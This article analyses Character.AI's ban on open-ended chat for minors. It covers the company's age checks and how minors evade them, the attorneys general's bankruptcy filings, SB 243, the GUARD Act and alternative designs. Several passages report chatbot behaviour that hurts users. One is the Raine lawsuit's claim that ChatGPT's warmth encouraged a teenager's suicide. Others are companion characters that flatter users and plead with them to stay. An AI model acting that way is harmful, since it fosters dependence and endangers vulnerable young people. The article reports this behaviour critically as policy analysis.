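Kathleen Farley of Chamber of Progress, a tech industry trade association, praised the ban as self-regulation and compared it to age ratings for films and video games. In her view, the US First Amendment encourages private companies to make such choices about their audience. Andy Burrows of the Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity set up in memory of a 14-year-old who took her own life, told the BBC that the company had acted only after sustained pressure from the media and politicians, and that it seemed to be acting before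 regulators forced it to.

Farley and Burrows can both be right. No law required the ban, but the company announced it while facing lawsuits, state inquiries and a new federal bill. Because the ban was voluntary, the company can also end it, and Anand already expected typed chat for minors to return in some form.

Garcia's objection is still valid. A year later, the company still doesn't appear to have published an error rate for its age model or the number of undeclared minors the model found.

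### Getting round the checks

Anand conceded that people can always get round age checks. A check that stops most minors may still be worth having, but its value depends on how many get through.

The easiest way was to do nothing, since a minor whom the model took for an adult never saw a prompt. Suppose that one in ten of the 18 million or so self-declared adults, or 1.8 million people, were really minors. A model that caught 60 percent of them would leave 720,000 in open-ended chat, and one that caught 90 percent would leave 180,000. (These rates are only illustrations.)

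A minor whom the model flagged could break the rules by opening a new account with an adult birth date, and the model would at first have had no conversations to judge. They could also ask an older sibling to take the selfie, or try their own face. Yoti's software accepted a quarter of 17-year-olds in the Australian test, but Character.AI required high confidence, so its selfie check may have let fewer through. A 13-year-old would have found it much harder to pass with their own face, because their estimated age would usually fall well below the limit.

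Researchers could test the model by opening accounts with adult birth dates, chatting the way teenagers do, and counting how many accounts it flagged. Nobody appears to have published such a test since November 2025.

Kentucky alleges that the restriction reached only self-declared minors. If that were entirely true, no adult with an adult birth date on file would have lost access. Complaints from users who said they were adults suggest that the model acted on something besides the birth date. The complaints aren't conclusive, because some of these users may once have entered the wrong date, and others may not have been adults. Even if the model did flag some adults by mistake, it wasn't necessarily good at finding minors.

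### Moving to other apps

Anand said the company's earlier limits had sent many minors to less safe platforms. If the ban did the same, it could have made Character.AI safer without making teenagers much safer.

Some of the most relevant evidence comes from pornography laws. Less than two months before the ban, New York University researchers described in *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (Tech Policy Press, 2025) what happened after Louisiana and other US states required age checks on pornography sites. Some users began using VPNs, which hide a user's location, and others moved to sites that ignored the law. In the month after similar rules took effect in Britain, non-compliant sites gained many British visitors. The researchers warned that restrictions on chatbots might push children towards offshore companies, or towards models they could run on their own computers with few safeguards.

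These findings only partly apply to Character.AI. Adults use pornography sites too, so a rise in visits to a non-compliant site doesn't show how many of the new visitors are minors. The findings may mostly reflect the behavior of adults who refuse to prove their age.

VPNs also help less against Character.AI's checks than against a state law, which a user can escape by appearing to be outside the state. Character.AI classified accounts, and a VPN doesn't change an account's birth date or conversations. A VPN might have helped some Americans in the first weeks, when the checks ran only in the United States.

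However, switching apps was probably easier for Character.AI's teenagers. The ban covered only one company, so its rivals could keep serving minors wherever the law allowed. Users could also recreate a favourite character elsewhere, though they would lose their past conversations with it.

Whether switching cancels out the benefit depends on how many teenagers switch and how much riskier the other apps are. If half of those who lose access move to an app that is twice as risky, and the rest stop using chatbots, the total risk stays the same. If only a quarter move, the total risk falls by half. Nobody seems to have published either number for Character.AI.

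The ban may also have hurt teenagers who had come to depend on a character. They had less than four weeks, with a shrinking daily limit on chat time, before the conversations stopped. If long conversations can create a strong attachment, as supporters of the ban argue, ending them quickly will probably distress the most attached users. Futurism described Character.AI's users as in "full meltdown" after the announcement, but Reddit posts are weak evidence of lasting harm, and nobody can confirm the posters' ages. No published study appears to have followed teenagers through the cut-off. The risk seems to me a reason to withdraw the chats more slowly and with more support, rather than to leave minors in open-ended chat.

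### What the states told the bankruptcy court

On 14 October 2026, two days after the company filed for bankruptcy, attorneys general for 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a 28-page notice with the court (Rijo, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, 2026). The states wanted to warn the court and potential buyers about unresolved problems. The notice was not a lawsuit or a formal objection to a sale, but the states reserved the right to object later.

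According to Bot Mutiny, the states wrote that their investigations had found possible violations, including insufficient age assurance, misleading claims about safety, and minors' exposure to sexual and violent content. They had tried and failed to agree on remedies with the company before the bankruptcy. At that point only Kentucky's attorney general had sued. Kentucky's claims include that the company failed to use age gates, obtain parental consent or verify identities, according to a summary on the legal-news site Mondaq.

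The states made four criticisms of the ban on open-ended chat for minors:

- It covers only users whom the company correctly identifies as minors.
- Users can circumvent it.
- It doesn't reach Stories.
- It is voluntary, so the company or a buyer could reverse it at any time.

All four accurately describe the policy. The first is true of any age limit, and Anand had conceded the second. But neither criticism shows how many minors were still using open-ended chat, and the published accounts of the notice don't mention any test of the new checks.

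The criticism of Stories is more open to dispute. Anand told the BBC that the storytelling features planned for teenagers would be "far safer" than an open-ended bot. Nomisha Kurian, who has researched AI safety, also thought it sensible to separate creative play from more personal and emotionally sensitive exchanges. A guided plot gives a teenager less opportunity to confide in a character, which may reduce emotional dependence, but it doesn't prevent the romantic and violent material that Kentucky had complained about.

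The notice's claim that minors' data was misclassified as adult data covers 2022 to 2025, when Character.AI mostly relied on declared birth dates. The claim is plausible, but it doesn't show that the new model or Persona's checks failed. Those checks began only at the end of that period, so the claim would be just as plausible if they had worked perfectly.

The states set nine conditions for a buyer. Bot Mutiny describes two that concern age directly. The buyer would have to use age assurance that doesn't rely only on declared birth dates and restrict minors' open-ended chats. Character.AI had already announced both measures, so these conditions would mainly stop a new owner from dropping them.

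Besides their demands about age, the states wanted the buyer to remove characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or lawyers, and to provide safeguards for users in crisis. They asked for a privacy programme, advertising opt-outs that work across devices, and limits on training models on chats without users' valid consent. They also wanted all users to be able to delete their data before a sale, and an end to misleading claims about safety and about whether characters are human.

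On 5 November, the company filed a draft contract for buyers of the platform with none of the nine conditions. Rijo (2026) noted in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the court could still add protections in its order approving a sale. The draft also excluded attorneys general's investigations and objections from its definition of a "material adverse effect", the contract's test for a serious problem with the business.

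Later that month, a coalition of 41 states and the District of Columbia formally objected. Hong quotes its argument that the platform "cannot be transferred without the safeguards" required by state consumer protection and companion-chatbot laws. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company wrote that the winning bidder was committed to maintaining its safety standards. That is weaker protection than a condition in the court's order, especially as the November contract put no safety obligations on the buyer after the sale.

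### What the law requires

California's SB 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, imposes extra duties on a companion chatbot company when it knows that a user is a minor. The company must tell the user that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit material. The law as signed doesn't require companies to verify anyone's age, though *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) named it among the rules for which chatbot companies would need some form of age assurance.

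Character.AI's ban went further than SB 243, which lets minors keep chatting. Because the law depends on whether a company knows that a user is a minor, it also gives companies an incentive not to check. A company that never investigates its users' ages can more easily claim not to know them than one whose model has flagged a user as a minor.

The federal GUARD Act, introduced the day before Character.AI's announcement, would be much stricter. The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), a revised text from the bill's sponsor, Josh Hawley, would require companies to keep minors off AI companions altogether. Its definition of a companion includes a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship and presents itself as a fictional character, which would cover much of Character.AI.

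On the day the law took effect, companies would have to freeze every existing companion account until its owner proved they were an adult. New users would also have to prove their age, and companies would have to repeat the checks periodically. A birth date alone wouldn't be enough. Companies could use a government ID, age information from a bank or app-store account backed by a verified ID, or another "commercially reasonable method". Each violation could cost up to $250,000.

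Character.AI treated users as adults unless it had a reason to think otherwise, whereas the GUARD Act would require everyone to pass a check before being treated as an adult. In the earlier example of 900 adults and 100 minors, Character.AI would ask 45 adults for proof of age at the middle setting, while the GUARD Act would require it to ask all 900.

The revised text addresses some of the privacy objections. Companies would have to collect as little age-verification data as possible and keep it no longer than reasonably necessary, and they could not sell or transfer it. EFF, a digital-rights group, still considers the checks intrusive. For example, it says a parent deployed in the military might have to provide sensitive personal or financial information before setting up an AI storyteller for a young child.

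The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Senator Hawley's office, 2026). A few days later, *Unanimous Senate Judiciary Committee Advances GUARD Act* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that no floor vote had been scheduled. In the latest confirmed step, the committee sent the *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) to the full Senate on 11 May. The revised text delays the rules until 180 days after enactment, so they wouldn't apply until June 2027 even if the bill became law in December 2026.

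### Would another approach have worked better?

There were at least four ways to protect minors on a service like this, and companies can combine them:

| Approach | Adults who must prove their age | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ID check for everyone | All | Excludes adults without an ID and collects sensitive documents |
| Facial age estimation for everyone | All, with a selfie | Often misjudges people close to 18 |
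| Age prediction with an appeal | Only those flagged | Misses minors whose behaviour resembles an adult's |
| Safer design for all ages | None | Leaves minors in open-ended chat |

An ID check for everyone would probably have caught the most minors, although some would have borrowed an ID. It would also have shut out many more adults, both those without an ID and those who refused to show one.

The Age Verification Providers Association, a trade body for companies that sell age checks, favours certified facial age estimation, in which an independent body tests the software against a standard. Its members would profit from wider use, but certification would address part of Garcia's objection by giving the public an error rate. It wouldn't make the estimates more reliable for people close to 18.

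ChatGPT also uses age prediction and lets users appeal through Persona. OpenAI planned its system to limit teenagers' exposure to sexual content and other risky material, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. An adult wrongly flagged as a minor on ChatGPT therefore gets a more restricted chatbot, while on Character.AI they lost open-ended chat completely. OpenAI can more easily choose a strict threshold because each false positive does less harm.

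The disadvantage of ChatGPT's approach is that a correctly identified teenager can still talk to the chatbot. Character.AI had already tried a more restricted model for teenagers and decided that it might not be enough. In their lawsuit against OpenAI, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine claimed that ChatGPT's conversational warmth had encouraged their son to take his own life. If the danger comes from the relationship with the chatbot, Character.AI's ban protects teenagers better than ChatGPT's restrictions do. If it comes mostly from explicit or dangerous content, ChatGPT's restrictions may provide much of the same protection while burdening adults less.

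Ambrose (2026) argued against both age verification and blanket bans in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Ambrose preferred transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. But parental controls are limited if they work like Character.AI's Parental Insights, which parents could use only if their teenager invited them.

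Jain's argument for changing the product is stronger, because safeguards for all ages also protect minors whom the model misclassifies as adults. Character.AI made some changes of this kind in 2026. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company announced measures to direct users who mention suicide or self-harm to support, and to monitor conversations more closely. A company could go further and make its characters less flattering, or stop them from pleading with users to stay. Some adults would dislike those changes, but they wouldn't have to show anyone their face or an ID.
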